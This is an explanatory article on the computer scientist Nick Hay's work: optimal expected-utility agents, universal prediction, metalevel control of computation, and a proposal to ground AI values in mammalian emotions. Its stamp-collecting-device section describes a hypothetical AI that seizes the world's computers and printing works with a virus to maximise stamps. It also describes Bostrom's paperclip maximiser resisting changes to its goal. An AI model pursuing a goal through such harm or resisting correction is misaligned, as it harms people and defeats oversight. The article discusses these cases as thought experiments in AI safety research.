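# Nick Hay: work and public views, from the Singularity Institute to Encultured AI

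## Hay's career in outline, and the stamp collecting device

Nick Hay (Nicholas James Hay) is a New Zealand computer scientist. Most of Hay's research is on the theory of how artificial agents should make decisions. A smaller part, nearly all of it co-authored, is on how to make such agents safe. Hay also wrote "The Stamp Collecting Device", a short thought experiment about a machine that wrecks the world by doing exactly what its owner built it to do.

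Nick Hay studied computer science at the University of Auckland, writing a bachelor's thesis in 2005 and a master's thesis in February 2007. In the same period Hay wrote for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set up in 2000 to work on smarter-than-human AI. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Hay completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, under the AI researcher Stuart Russell, on how an agent can learn to control its own computations. Hay then worked on control at Vicarious, a company building AI for robots. In 2022 Hay and Andrew Critch announced Encultured AI, a start-up that first planned to make a video game for testing AI systems. According to a staff profile from the Vicarious years, The Org's *Nick Hay*, Hay was also interested more broadly in developing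 AI safely for the benefit of humanity, and in how the cognitive sciences might help.

Hay wrote for the Singularity Institute and exchanged ideas with people there. The institute started its blog in 2007, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In his master's thesis that year, Hay thanked Yudkowsky for comments on a draft and for conversations that led to some of its more philosophical sections. The institute was founded to create Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and set out to describe what design would produce such a mind. Researchers now more often speak of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually value. The stamp collecting device is an argument that this problem exists, and Hay had most of its parts ready by 2005.

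### Agents that achieve what we want

*Optimal Agents* (Hay 2005), a talk on the bachelor's thesis work, starts with an everyday definition of AI, "making things that achieve what we want", and then puts each half of the phrase into mathematics.

The "things" are agents. An agent receives inputs from its surroundings and sends outputs back, and has no other contact with them. Formally it is just a function from the inputs so far to the next output. "What we want" becomes a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since nobody knows for certain what an action will lead to, the agent weighs each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. This sum is the expected utility:

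E[U | a] = Σ U(e) · P(e | a)

Here *a* is the action, *e* runs over the possible outcomes, and P(e | a) is the probability of that outcome given that action.

Hay's example is a robot that looks for pets. Finding a turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. One plan finds a turtle with probability 0.6 and a spider with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 6 − 4 = 2. The other finds a cat with probability 0.8, nothing with probability 0.15 and a spider with probability 0.05, so its expected utility is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The robot chooses the second plan, even though that plan cannot find a turtle, the most valuable pet.

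The master's thesis has a companion example about racing drivers that already contains much of the stamp collecting device. Three drivers agree on how likely each strategy is to bring first, second or third place. One prefers first to second to third and drives safely. Another cares only about winning and takes risks. A rival is blackmailing the third, who tries to lose. The drivers behave differently despite having the same knowledge, because the formula puts knowledge in P and goals in U, and neither affects the other.

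An optimal agent is one whose expected utility no other agent can exceed. Hay derived what such an agent does at each step. It builds a tree of every possible future, in which its own outputs alternate with the world's responses. It scores the end of each branch by expected utility and works backwards, taking the maximum over its own outputs and the average over the world's responses. In effect, it plans for every contingency in its whole life before it does anything. One of the applications in the talk is an agent attached to part of the board in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and sometimes form small travelling patterns called gliders. The utility function counts gliders, so the optimal agent tries to fill the board's history with as many as it can. The later thought experiment is nearly the same, with stamps in place of gliders and the Earth in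 place of the board.

In the talk, Hay also criticized reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In his scheme, this is the special case where the utility is the sum of the rewards, and it includes AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hay objected that nobody builds a machine so that it can receive a lot of reward. Reward is useful only as long as something, such as a person at the controls, ties it to what people care about, and if the tie is imperfect, the agent will generally not do what they want. He called this the "genie problem". He thought reward was more like controlling a drug addict's supply than like parents teaching children, as some people suggest, but added that it was really like neither.

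As an alternative, Hay suggested that an agent could perhaps learn people's utility function from them, since they do not know it well enough to program it (if they have one, which he left open). He listed this as future work and asked that the problem be solved "rigorously and without anthropomorphism", meaning without assuming that a machine resembles a person inside.

### Universal semimeasures

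An optimal agent needs some way of predicting the world, but the 2005 framework does not specify one. Hay's master's thesis, *Universal Semimeasures* (2007), is a detailed study of an ideal way to make those predictions.

A semimeasure predicts a sequence of symbols by assigning to each finite string *x* the probability that the sequence begins with *x*. The empty string has probability 1, since every sequence begins with it. The probabilities of all the one-symbol continuations of *x* add up to at most the probability of *x*, and any shortfall is the probability that the sequence is exactly *x*. The "semi" refers to this shortfall. For example, if the next symbol at each step is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, the sequence ends at that step with probability 1/4.

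Now suppose the sequence is the output of a computer running a program about which one knows nothing, so that each bit of the program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any particular program of *n* bits then has probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that the output begins with *x* is the total for all the programs that would produce it:

μ(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, except those that merely add bits to a shorter program already in the sum. Here |p| is the length of *p* in bits. If the computer is universal, meaning it can imitate every other computer, μ is a universal semimeasure.

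A simple example shows the preference for short programs. Suppose the symbols so far are 01010101, and only two programs print them. One is 5 bits long and prints "01" for ever. The other is 12 bits long and prints the same eight symbols followed by an endless run of 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 128 to 1, so the predictor gives probability 128/129, a little over 99 per cent, to the next symbol being 0. The predictor needs no separate rule favouring simple patterns, because short programs are more likely to turn up by chance.

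Hay's central theorem limits how far the universal predictor can fall behind any rival, meaning any predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The theorem measures a predictor's error as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so each halving of that probability adds one bit. The universal predictor's total error exceeds a rival's by at most the number of bits needed to imitate that rival on the universal computer. Hay named this number simulation complexity. If imitation takes 20 bits, the universal predictor falls at most 20 bits behind, however long the sequence is. The thesis also strengthened the usual definition of universality so that it covers sequences that end.

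No machine can run this predictor, because that would require determining which programs eventually halt, and no general method can do so. Hay treats it as an ideal to approximate and as an "existence proof for systems that predict better than humans".

Hay ends the thesis by speculating about whether the sequences people meet are simple enough for the predictor to predict well. An uncompressed film, for example, is about a trillion bits long. But if the laws of physics are compact, a fairly short program might simulate the entire universe, search the result for human civilisation and print out the film. Hay admits that it is hard to say how long such a program would be.

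### The stamp collecting device

A long extract from the post survives in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, a biographical page that also lists Hay's posts "Anthropomorphic AI" and "Solomonoff Induction". (Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is prediction by the weighted sum over programs just described.) A stamp collector who is also an AI enthusiast builds a device. It works in four steps:

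1. For one year the device has a connection to the internet, over which it sends and receives packets of data.
2. It contains a model of the universe, which gives the likelihood of each state of the world, predicts incoming packets and simulates the effect of outgoing ones.
3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model runs forward to the final state and counts the stamps collected.
4. The device sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

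The stamp collecting device is the optimal agent of 2005, described without symbols. Packets are its inputs and outputs, the model of the universe supplies P, and the number of stamps is U. The post simplifies the earlier work by having the device pick a sequence instead of a tree with a plan for every reply.

The post concludes that the device floods the world with stamps. The example below shows why, using invented numbers and only three possible sequences.

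| Sequence of messages | Possible results | Expected stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Bid in online auctions with the owner's money | 90%: 200 stamps; 10%: none | 180 |
| Write honestly to collectors everywhere and ask for their duplicates | 50%: 20,000 stamps; 50%: 1,000 | 10,500 |
| Spread a virus that seizes computers and turns the world's printing works over to stamps | 1%: 10 billion stamps; 99%: none | 100 million |

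The virus yields nearly ten thousand times as many expected stamps as the polite letters, even though it fails 99 times in 100. Its chance of success would have to drop to about one in a million before the two options were equal. The table has no column for damage because the device doesn't score it. Ruined businesses and wrecked power grids appear in its model as facts about the final state, but they affect the ranking only if they change the number of stamps.

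Hay anticipated objections in the post. Readers might expect the device to see that infecting the internet to get stamps is stupid and not what its owner meant. They might also expect it to wonder whether there is a better goal than stamps, or to be satisfied with 170,000 of them. Hay's reply is that the device's complete design is given, and it contains no step at which any of this could happen: "It simply selects the output maximizing the number of stamps." In the Lifeboat Foundation extract, the device is described as "not well understood by analogy to humans".

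The reply applies even if the device understands its owner. A good enough model of the universe includes the owner and would predict the owner's horror quite accurately. That prediction is part of P, and it would affect what the device does only if somebody had put the owner's wishes into U, where the collector put only stamps.

The question about 170,000 stamps deserves a little more attention than Hay gave it, since it amounts to a proposal for a different device. Suppose the collector caps the utility function, so that stamps beyond 170,000 count for nothing. With the invented numbers, the virus is now worth 1 per cent of 170,000, or 1,700, so the device chooses the letters, which are worth 10,500. The cap helps here only because the virus is unreliable. If the virus's chance of success were above roughly 6 per cent, the device would choose it despite the cap, because the utility function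 still ignores the harm. A more capable machine's viruses would presumably work more often.

### Paperclips, and other stamp collectors

The closest relative of Hay's stamp collecting device is an older thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also warned, as Hay did, that treating such a machine as a kind of person leads to misconceptions. Bostrom's paper and Hay's genie problem both draw on the proverb that we should be careful what we wish for, because we might get it.

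The reader has to grant more for Bostrom's example than for Hay's. Bostrom's machine is an autonomous intellect far beyond any human one, with plans and initiative of its own, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom argues that it would resist because an agent that now has goal X will see that switching to goal Y makes X less likely. Hay's machine is a counting loop that has no initiative and does not improve itself. A reader who doubts that a superintelligence could be so single-minded can object to Bostrom that a mind that clever would reconsider its goal. This objection doesn't apply to Hay's device, because it has no mind. But the device is also less realistic, and the objections below focus on that.

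Bostrom was also more hopeful on one point, suggesting that people might ask a superintelligence to work out what they intended by a request, so that clumsy wording would do less damage. Hay's post does not rule out such a machine, which would pursue its owner's intention instead of stamps.

The stamp collector example has since appeared without Hay's name. In June 2015 Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, presented a "deadly stamp collector" on the YouTube channel Computerphile. The catalogue entry for the eight-minute episode, TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), gives no origin for the idea. The entry for a 2017 follow-up, TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020), refers to "his 'Killer Stamp Collector' example", as though it were Miles's own. These catalogue blurbs are poor evidence of what Miles knew or acknowledged.

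A later allegory, which also does not mention Hay, uses a stamp-collecting robot for a different purpose. Philosophers in the story decide that the robot cannot really be after stamps, because it only has access to a counter in its own memory. The narrator disagrees and offers the robot a choice between one real stamp and a higher counter, and the robot takes the stamp. Hay drew the same distinction in 2005, between an agent that maximises its reward signal and one that maximises something in the world. The stamp collecting device is the second kind, so showing it a large number would not stop it from pursuing stamps.

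### Two objections

Nobody could build the device as described. A full-sized internet packet holds about 12,000 bits, so there are some 10^3,612 different packets, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and the device has to consider every possible year-long sequence of them. Its model of the universe would be no easier to obtain. Hay knew this, having just written a thesis about a predictor that no computer can run. The 2005 talk defends the method, arguing that defining the problem of AI properly means solving it with unlimited computing power, and that if we cannot solve it under those conditions, we cannot solve it at all. Work on AIXI takes the same approach. The web demonstration *AIXIjs* introduces such models as attempts to say what rational behaviour would be "if computation weren't an issue".

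The objection about computation does weaken Hay's argument somewhat. A machine that can examine only a few thousand likely sequences may never find the virus, in which case it harmlessly buys stamps at auction. The end of the world in Hay's post therefore depends on a very wide search and a very good model. But even a machine with a limited search ranks the sequences it finds by how many stamps they produce, without regard for harm. How soon that matters depends on how good the search gets.

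Step 3 has a further difficulty, which Hay had noticed in 2005. A machine can learn by comparing its predictions of the next input with the input it receives. It can't check its beliefs about how many stamps there really are in the same way, because it observes the world only through its inputs. "Count the stamps" is one line in the post, but writing a program that could find the stamps in a simulated universe, and not be fooled by pictures of stamps, is itself an unsolved problem.

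The other objection is more serious. Developers make today's AI systems by training a large network on examples and then adjusting it according to how well people or automatic graders rate what it does, rather than by writing down a quantity to maximise in the world and attaching a search to it. Although the training process has an explicit target, the resulting network may not have one, and nobody can inspect the network and find a written goal such as collecting stamps.

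This undercuts a step that Hay's reply to the doubting reader depends on. We know the device will have no second thoughts because we have its complete design. We have every number in a trained network but no design in that sense, so we can't give the same reply about it. Perhaps the network does take into account what its user meant. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so comparing it with a person, though risky, is more reasonable than comparing the four-step device with one. Anyone who cites the stamp collector as proof of what a trained system will do still has to show that the system works like the device, which is the hard part.

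A machine without an explicit goal, unlike Hay's stamp collector, could still be dangerous. The paperclip example has been revised on this point, according to the reference entry on the forum LessWrong. Many people took the story to be about humans giving a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people aim at a sensible goal, but the machine's internal processes settle on something that looks arbitrary from outside. The entry therefore renamed the paperclips "squiggles", so that nobody would suppose a factory owner had ordered them. In this version, the trouble starts with the lack of an explicit goal, because the builders do not know what they have built.

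## Berkeley: how an agent should choose what to compute

The stamp collecting device simulates every possible sequence of messages without using any time or energy. A real machine uses time or energy for each simulation, so it has to choose which ones to run and when to stop and act. This is the problem of metalevel control, which Hay studied in his doctoral research at Berkeley.

A program playing a board game against the clock might have thirty legal moves and time to simulate a few thousand ways the game could continue. A simulation helps only if its result could change which move the program plays, so many of the simulations would be wasted. For example, simulating a move again would not change the program's choice if the move is already plainly terrible or plainly the best. Choosing the move is the object-level decision, and choosing what to simulate next, or when to stop simulating,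 is the metalevel decision.

According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that an agent could settle the metalevel decision by expected utility, like any other decision. Good wanted it for controlling search in chess, and later used the term "Type II rationality" for the behaviour of an agent that solves the metalevel problem optimally before it acts. Around 1990 Russell and Eric Wefald formulated the problem as a sequence of decisions, with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal, and applied this formulation to an Othello program.

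Hay and colleagues, including David Tolpin and Solomon Eyal Shimony of Ben-Gurion University, presented their paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to know what the best possible policy looks like and how to approximate it with little computation.

### The decision process

Suppose an agent must pick one of several options whose utilities it does not know, and can run computations that give evidence about them. Hay and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, the standard description of a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. A state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, which costs *c* and adds a result to the list, or it can stop. When it stops, it takes the option with the highest expected utility given the results, and that expected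 utility is its payoff. The value of a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state, is therefore

V = E[max μᵢ(S) − c·N]

Here N is the number of computations the agent runs, S is the state in which it stops, and μᵢ(S) is the expected utility of option *i* given the results in S. Until the agent stops, only its beliefs change.

In the paper's main example, each simulation of an option ends in success or failure, and the option's true success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *s* successes in *n* simulations, the option's expected utility is (s + 1)/(n + 2). An untried option is worth 1/2, and one that succeeded in its only simulation is worth 2/3.

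### Why simulating moves is not a bandit problem

By 2012 many game programs were choosing their simulations by a different theory. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many partly random continuations and builds a tree of the results. The usual rule for choosing which branch to simulate next was UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. UCT formed the core of the successful Go program MoGo.

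UCT comes from the theory of bandit problems. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance playing the machine that looks best against trying the others. One good rule, UCB1, is to play the machine with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is machine *i*'s average payout, nᵢ is the number of times the gambler has played it and *n* is the number of plays in total. The second term is a bonus for neglected machines. UCT applies this rule at each branching of the tree.

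Hay and colleagues argued, as two other groups had, that simulating moves is not a bandit problem. UCB1 spends most of its plays on the leading machine because that is how a gambler makes money and avoids losing it on bad machines. A program gets no reward from a simulated win, and simulating a bad move takes no longer than simulating a good one. After ten thousand simulations of the leading move, the program would usually learn more by simulating its closest rival.

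Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop. Their designers assumed an endless series of plays, whereas a game program must eventually move. MoGo's success suggested that UCT plays well, but these mismatches suggest that a rule designed for the right problem could play better.

### How long to think

On average, the best policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would expect to do if it knew every option's utility without having to compute anything. If that is 0.3 and *c* is 0.01, the best policy averages at most 30 computations. A policy that averaged more would do worse than stopping at once, because its computations would reduce the agent's expected utility by more than even perfect information could add.

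A single run can still go on much longer than the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. Whenever the second option has had as many simulated successes as failures, the agent's beliefs are the same as they were at the start. If another simulation was worth running then, it is worth running now, however many the agent has already run. So an unlucky agent can use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, while acting correctly at every step. Hay and colleagues write in their introduction that an optimal policy may "compute forever", which is a little strong, since they prove that this has probability zero.

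Some problems do have a hard limit on how many simulations are worth running. One example is a choice between an option with a known value of 1/2 and an option whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. After *n* simulations of the uncertain option, one more can improve the expected payoff by at most 1/(4(n + 3)). This maximum shrinks as *n* grows because each new result changes the estimated success rate less. If each simulation costs *c* = 0.01, the maximum equals the cost at *n* = 22, so no further simulation can improve the expected payoff by more than it costs. In general, the best policy for this problem runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations.

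### Why there is no fixed ranking

In 1979 the statistician John Gittins proved that, under certain conditions, a gambler facing a bandit problem can play optimally by scoring each machine from its own record alone and always playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues found a small counterexample showing that this method does not always work for a program choosing which simulations to run.

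Option 1 pays −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Option 2 pays 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, so it is worth 1 on average. Option 3 has a known value. The agent can pay 0.2 to learn exactly what option 1 pays, and the same for option 2. These are its expected payoffs, assuming it acts optimally after the first step:

| Value of option 3 | Stop at once | Look first at option 1 | Look first at option 2 |
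|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 |

When option 3 is worth 0, an agent that looks at option 1 finds 1.5 half the time and takes it. Otherwise it takes option 2 unseen, which is worth 1 on average. The overall average is 1.25, or 1.05 after subtracting 0.2 for looking. Looking at option 2 first is worse because its bad result, 0.25, is still better than option 3, so the agent has to look at option 1 as well, and take another deduction, before it has any reason to switch.

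When option 3 is worth 1, a bad result for option 2 is much more useful, because the agent has something better to fall back on. Half the time, the agent finds that option 2 is worth 1.75. Otherwise it pays a second fee to look at option 1, and ends up with either 1.5 or the 1 from option 3. Those outcomes average 1.25, or 1.05 after the second fee. The average of 1.75 and 1.05, less the first fee of 0.2, is 1.2.

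Options 1 and 2 are the same in both rows, but the right one to examine first changes. A score that depended only on an option's own record could not produce this change.

### The myopic and blinkered policies

Finding the best policy exactly usually takes too much computation, so the paper describes two approximations. The myopic policy, which goes back to Russell and Wefald, treats each computation as if it were the last one allowed. It continues only if one more computation would, on average, improve the decision by more than *c*.

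The myopic policy can stop too early because it considers only the next simulation. Suppose the known option is worth 0.7 and the other is untried. One success would raise the untried option to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so no single simulation can change the decision and the myopic policy stops. But two successes in a row, which have probability 1/3, would raise it to 3/4. The chance to switch options after two successes adds about 0.017 to the expected value, so if each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.001, the agent should continue. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy continues, the best policy does too, so the myopic policy's only possible error is stopping too early.

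The blinkered policy looks further ahead, but at only one option at a time. For each option, it works out the best plan assuming that all further simulations will be of that option, with the best of the others as a fixed alternative. In the success-or-failure example, each of these problems has the limit of 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, so a computer can solve it exactly. The policy then runs the most valuable simulation and starts again. In the case just described, it would continue, because it takes the value of two successes into account. The policy needs each computation to give information about only one option, a condition that becomes important in planning.

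In the three-option example, both approximations examine the right option first because they compare each option with the best of the rest instead of scoring it on its own.

### Tests on 25 options and on Go

Hay and colleagues first tested the policies on a choice among 25 options, each of which either succeeds or fails when simulated, over 1,000 trials and a wide range of simulation costs. They measured regret, the utility lost by not picking the best option plus the total cost of the simulations. The blinkered policy had clearly the lowest regret. UCB1 did worse even with a good stopping rule added, so the way it chose what to simulate also contributed to its poor results. The test suited the blinkered policy, because the options' success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the policy assumes.

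A Go program has no such distribution to start from. For Go, the paper instead derives an upper limit on how much the program could gain by spending its remaining N simulations on one move. For a move *i* that is not the current leader, the limit is

(2N(1 − x̄₁)/nᵢ) · exp(−1.37 (x̄₁ − x̄ᵢ)² nᵢ)

where x̄₁ is the leader's average result. The exponential makes the limit collapse for moves that are far behind. If the leader wins 60 per cent of its simulations, and two rivals with 100 simulations each win 50 and 30 per cent of theirs, the limit for the closer rival is more than 50,000 times the limit for the other. The program simulates the move with the highest limit, and stops when even that is too small to justify the cost.

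Hay and colleagues tested the new method in 9×9 Go against the UCT engine of Pachi, a leading open-source Go program, playing 1,000 games at each setting. Both sides could save unused simulations for later moves. At 10,000 simulations a move, the new method won 64 per cent of the games, far more than chance would explain. Its advantage was smaller with very few simulations, when stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, when saved simulations added little.

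The result supports the theory less than it seems to. The method applies the theory only at the root of the tree, where the program chooses its actual move. Below the root it uses UCT, because the goal there is to estimate how good a position is, and Hay and colleagues had "no better proposal" for that. They also tuned the stopping threshold on the same game, and the UCT engine was not Pachi's strongest.

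### The thesis: learning what to compute

Hay's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control* (2016), extends the theory. For the rest of the tree, Hay tried using reinforcement learning to train a program to choose simulations, rather than deriving a rule for choosing them.

The metalevel policy uses the current state of the search tree to pick the next computation. *Metalevel RL for MCTS*, Langlois's course slides on the thesis, lists the inputs to the policy's neural network. They include facts about each subtree, such as the number of visits and the average simulated result, and facts about its surroundings, such as its depth. To keep this fast, Hay stored the search as a "pointed tree", which has a marker on one node. The program moves the marker up or down and makes changes at that node, so it can update these facts locally without recalculating the whole tree.

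Hay's family of policies includes UCT and the search rule of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as special cases, so learning can start from a policy that already plays sensibly. Hay set the policy to imitate UCT, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning. In Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, the adjusted policy beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

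Langlois describes the experiments as limiting the number of simulated moves. That limit doesn't count the time the network takes to choose them, whereas UCT's formula takes almost no time to evaluate. In a game with a real clock, the learned policy would have to compensate for that extra time. Hay concluded more broadly that metalevel reinforcement learning could replace designing algorithms by hand. Neither the 2012 paper nor the thesis abstract discusses AI safety.

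### Models of human planning

Psychologists took up the framework because people also have more to think about than they have time for. Hay co-wrote a 2014 paper with Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and others that modelled people's choice between mental strategies as a metalevel problem.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, credit the decision process to Hay's 2012 paper and also test the blinkered policy. Their own method, BMPS, starts from the observation that the value of a computation lies somewhere between what the myopic policy assigns it and the value of perfect information. It learns from experience how to weight these quantities. They compared the methods on Hay's success-or-failure problem, with two to five options, and on a planning problem in which the agent pays to uncover rewards along the branches of a tree. The scores are average rewards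 after subtracting the cost of computing, and for planning they are per step:

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy achieves over 99 per cent of the best possible score on the problem it was built for. Its central assumption fails in planning, because one reward can lie on several routes and so affect the value of all of them. Callaway and colleagues therefore had to modify the policy for the tree, and BMPS outperformed the modified version.

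They also addressed the worry that deciding what to compute is itself a computation and may take more time than it saves. In their hypothetical example, an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while choosing which one to run takes a few thousandths of a second, so metareasoning is clearly worthwhile. It would be much less so in a game program that runs thousands of quick simulations.

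*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) also uses the definition of the decision process from Hay's 2012 paper to describe decision strategies in terms of which computations they perform and in what order.

### How long a language model should reason

Language models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every token (a fragment of a word) costs money. This has made metalevel control a practical problem again. Some of the new work cites Hay. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), on how long a planning program should run in real time, cites Hay and colleagues on choosing which simulation to run next. *Where Cognition Lives* (2026) measures the value of computation in a small artificial system and lists the 2012 paper among its predecessors.

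Research on language models themselves more often starts from Russell and Wefald than from Hay. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) credits Russell and Wefald, not Hay, when it introduces the value of computation. Its training method scores each chain of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model writes four chains per question, and the researchers train it on those that score above the average. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average chain was 146 tokens long, compared with 215 under an earlier method that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was 63.5 per cent, against 61.9 for the earlier method, which is too close to call a real improvement.

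A more recent system, *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), is closer in form to Hay's decision process. It uses a small second model trained to monitor a reasoning model. At the end of a paragraph, the second model can let the reasoning continue or instruct the reasoning model to use shorter steps, skip ahead or conclude. The state is the text so far, and concluding corresponds to Hay's decision to stop. The paper's introduction takes the idea of metareasoning from cognitive science, citing Lieder and Griffiths, and does not mention Hay.

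With this controller, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 53 per cent less and its average accuracy rose by 4.7 points. Wen and colleagues describe the gains in accuracy as consistent, but on a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 62.3 to 62.1 per cent. That model's text also became 46 per cent shorter, so the trade is still good for anyone paying by the token.

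Hay's agent updates its beliefs correctly, so another computation can never lower the expected value of its decision, and its only reason to stop is to save time or computing resources. A language model, however, can reason its way out of a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks such reversals and finds that the benefit of each extra stretch of reasoning shrinks as the budget grows. Stopping early can sometimes improve a language model's answer even when there is no need to save computation.

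## Research on mammalian values, and on robots at Vicarious

In 2005 Hay suggested that a machine might learn people's utility function from them, but left the method for future work. He returned to the problem with Gopal Sarma of Emory University's School of Medicine. A machine that learns what people want has to start from some guess, and in *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) proposed basing that guess on the emotions people share with other mammals. The Org's staff profile mentions Hay's interest in how the cognitive sciences might help make AI safe, which is clearest in this paper and its follow-ups.

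### The argument of "Mammalian Value Systems"

Sarma and Hay begin with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Their example is a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. The robot does this because its designers failed to make it recognise that the family loves the animal, not out of malice.

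Nobody could write down every fact of this kind in advance. Sarma and Hay therefore follow Russell, Hay's former supervisor, in wanting the machine to start out uncertain about human values and infer them from what people do. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Usually many rewards would explain it, so the learner's initial assumptions matter a lot. With better assumptions, it could learn from fewer examples and so do less damage if it is already acting in the world while it learns.

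To find better assumptions, Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They argue that much of what we call our values came later than the mammalian part, from thinking and history, and that a machine could learn this from observation, for instance by analysing all of human literature and cinema. The machine would start with the mammalian values, which might be much simpler than the variety of human societies suggests.

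The paper distinguishes "anthropomorphic bias", the assumption that any AI will behave like a human, from "anthropomorphic design", which means deliberately building a particular AI that has important things in common with the human mind. Sarma and Hay think alignment may require such design. This need not contradict Hay's long-standing warnings against thinking of machines as people, which concerned the bias.

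For the mammalian part they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, whose work Hay and Critch drew on again at Encultured AI. Panksepp identified seven emotional systems and wrote their names in capitals. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* explains that SEEKING drives animals to explore for resources, RAGE to compete for them, FEAR to escape danger and LUST to find mates. CARE is the nurturing of offspring, PANIC/GRIEF is distress at separation, and PLAY is the wrestling and chasing through which young animals bond and learn social limits. The main evidence is that electrically stimulating particular places deep in the brain, below the cortex, easily produces powerful, unlearned emotional responses, as Panksepp (2011) reports in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*.

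PLAY shows how such a system could improve a machine's first guess. Suppose a household robot sees two children wrestling and has to work out whether they want to carry on or be rescued. Sarma and Hay note that play can look like aggression, but that playing animals often take turns being on top. Suppose each switch is three times as likely in play as in a fight, and the robot leaves the children alone once it is 99 per cent sure they are playing. It needs to see five switches if it starts at even odds, but only three if information about PLAY lets it start at 90 per cent.

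A robot that starts with a confident guess needs more evidence to correct it if the guess is wrong. Suppose the children are really fighting, and each sign of this is three times as likely in a fight as in play. The robot that started with even odds needs five signs to be 99 per cent sure they are fighting, and the robot that started by expecting play needs seven, so the proposal depends on whether Panksepp was right.

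### The dispute over inborn emotions

In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2022) argues that people inherited a defensive survival circuit from other mammals, rather than a fear circuit. In his view, this circuit detects threats and starts the behaviour and bodily changes that help an animal survive them, while the cortex produces fear itself. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct their emotions, using concepts they have learned. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) reports her criticism that the research it relies on may rest on questionable interpretations of studies whose methods are of uncertain reliability and whose results may not apply widely.

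In *Affect before diagnosis*, White (2026) replies in defense of Panksepp's view. Panksepp had sixteen graduate students each watch a pair of rats and try to identify the one whose cortex had been removed at three days old. Twelve chose wrongly, because the rat without a cortex seemed livelier and more interested in the world. In people, surgeons rarely produce emotion by stimulating the cortex, but stimulating deeper parts of the brain has made some Parkinson's patients laugh and report real mirth.

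This is good evidence that the deeper circuits drive emotional behaviour, which LeDoux already accepts. He disputes whether they produce the feeling, and a rat cannot report what it feels. The stimulation evidence is also mixed, since the patients who cried when stimulated felt no sadness. White concedes that the number seven is "almost certainly an artifact" of where the research happened to arrive.

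Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, thinks that much of the dispute comes from confusing emotional states with concepts and experiences of emotion. A patient known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain, handled snakes and spiders without fear but could describe what frightens people and how they respond, and so had the concept of fear without the state. Adolphs concludes that emotional states depend on structures below the cortex, in humans as in other animals, and that Barrett's theory is really about concepts. This supports Panksepp's view of where emotional states are located, but not his whole list of them. Adolphs suggests that the brain's reward pathway, which Sarma and Hay associate with SEEKING, may be better considered a general motivational system than an emotion.

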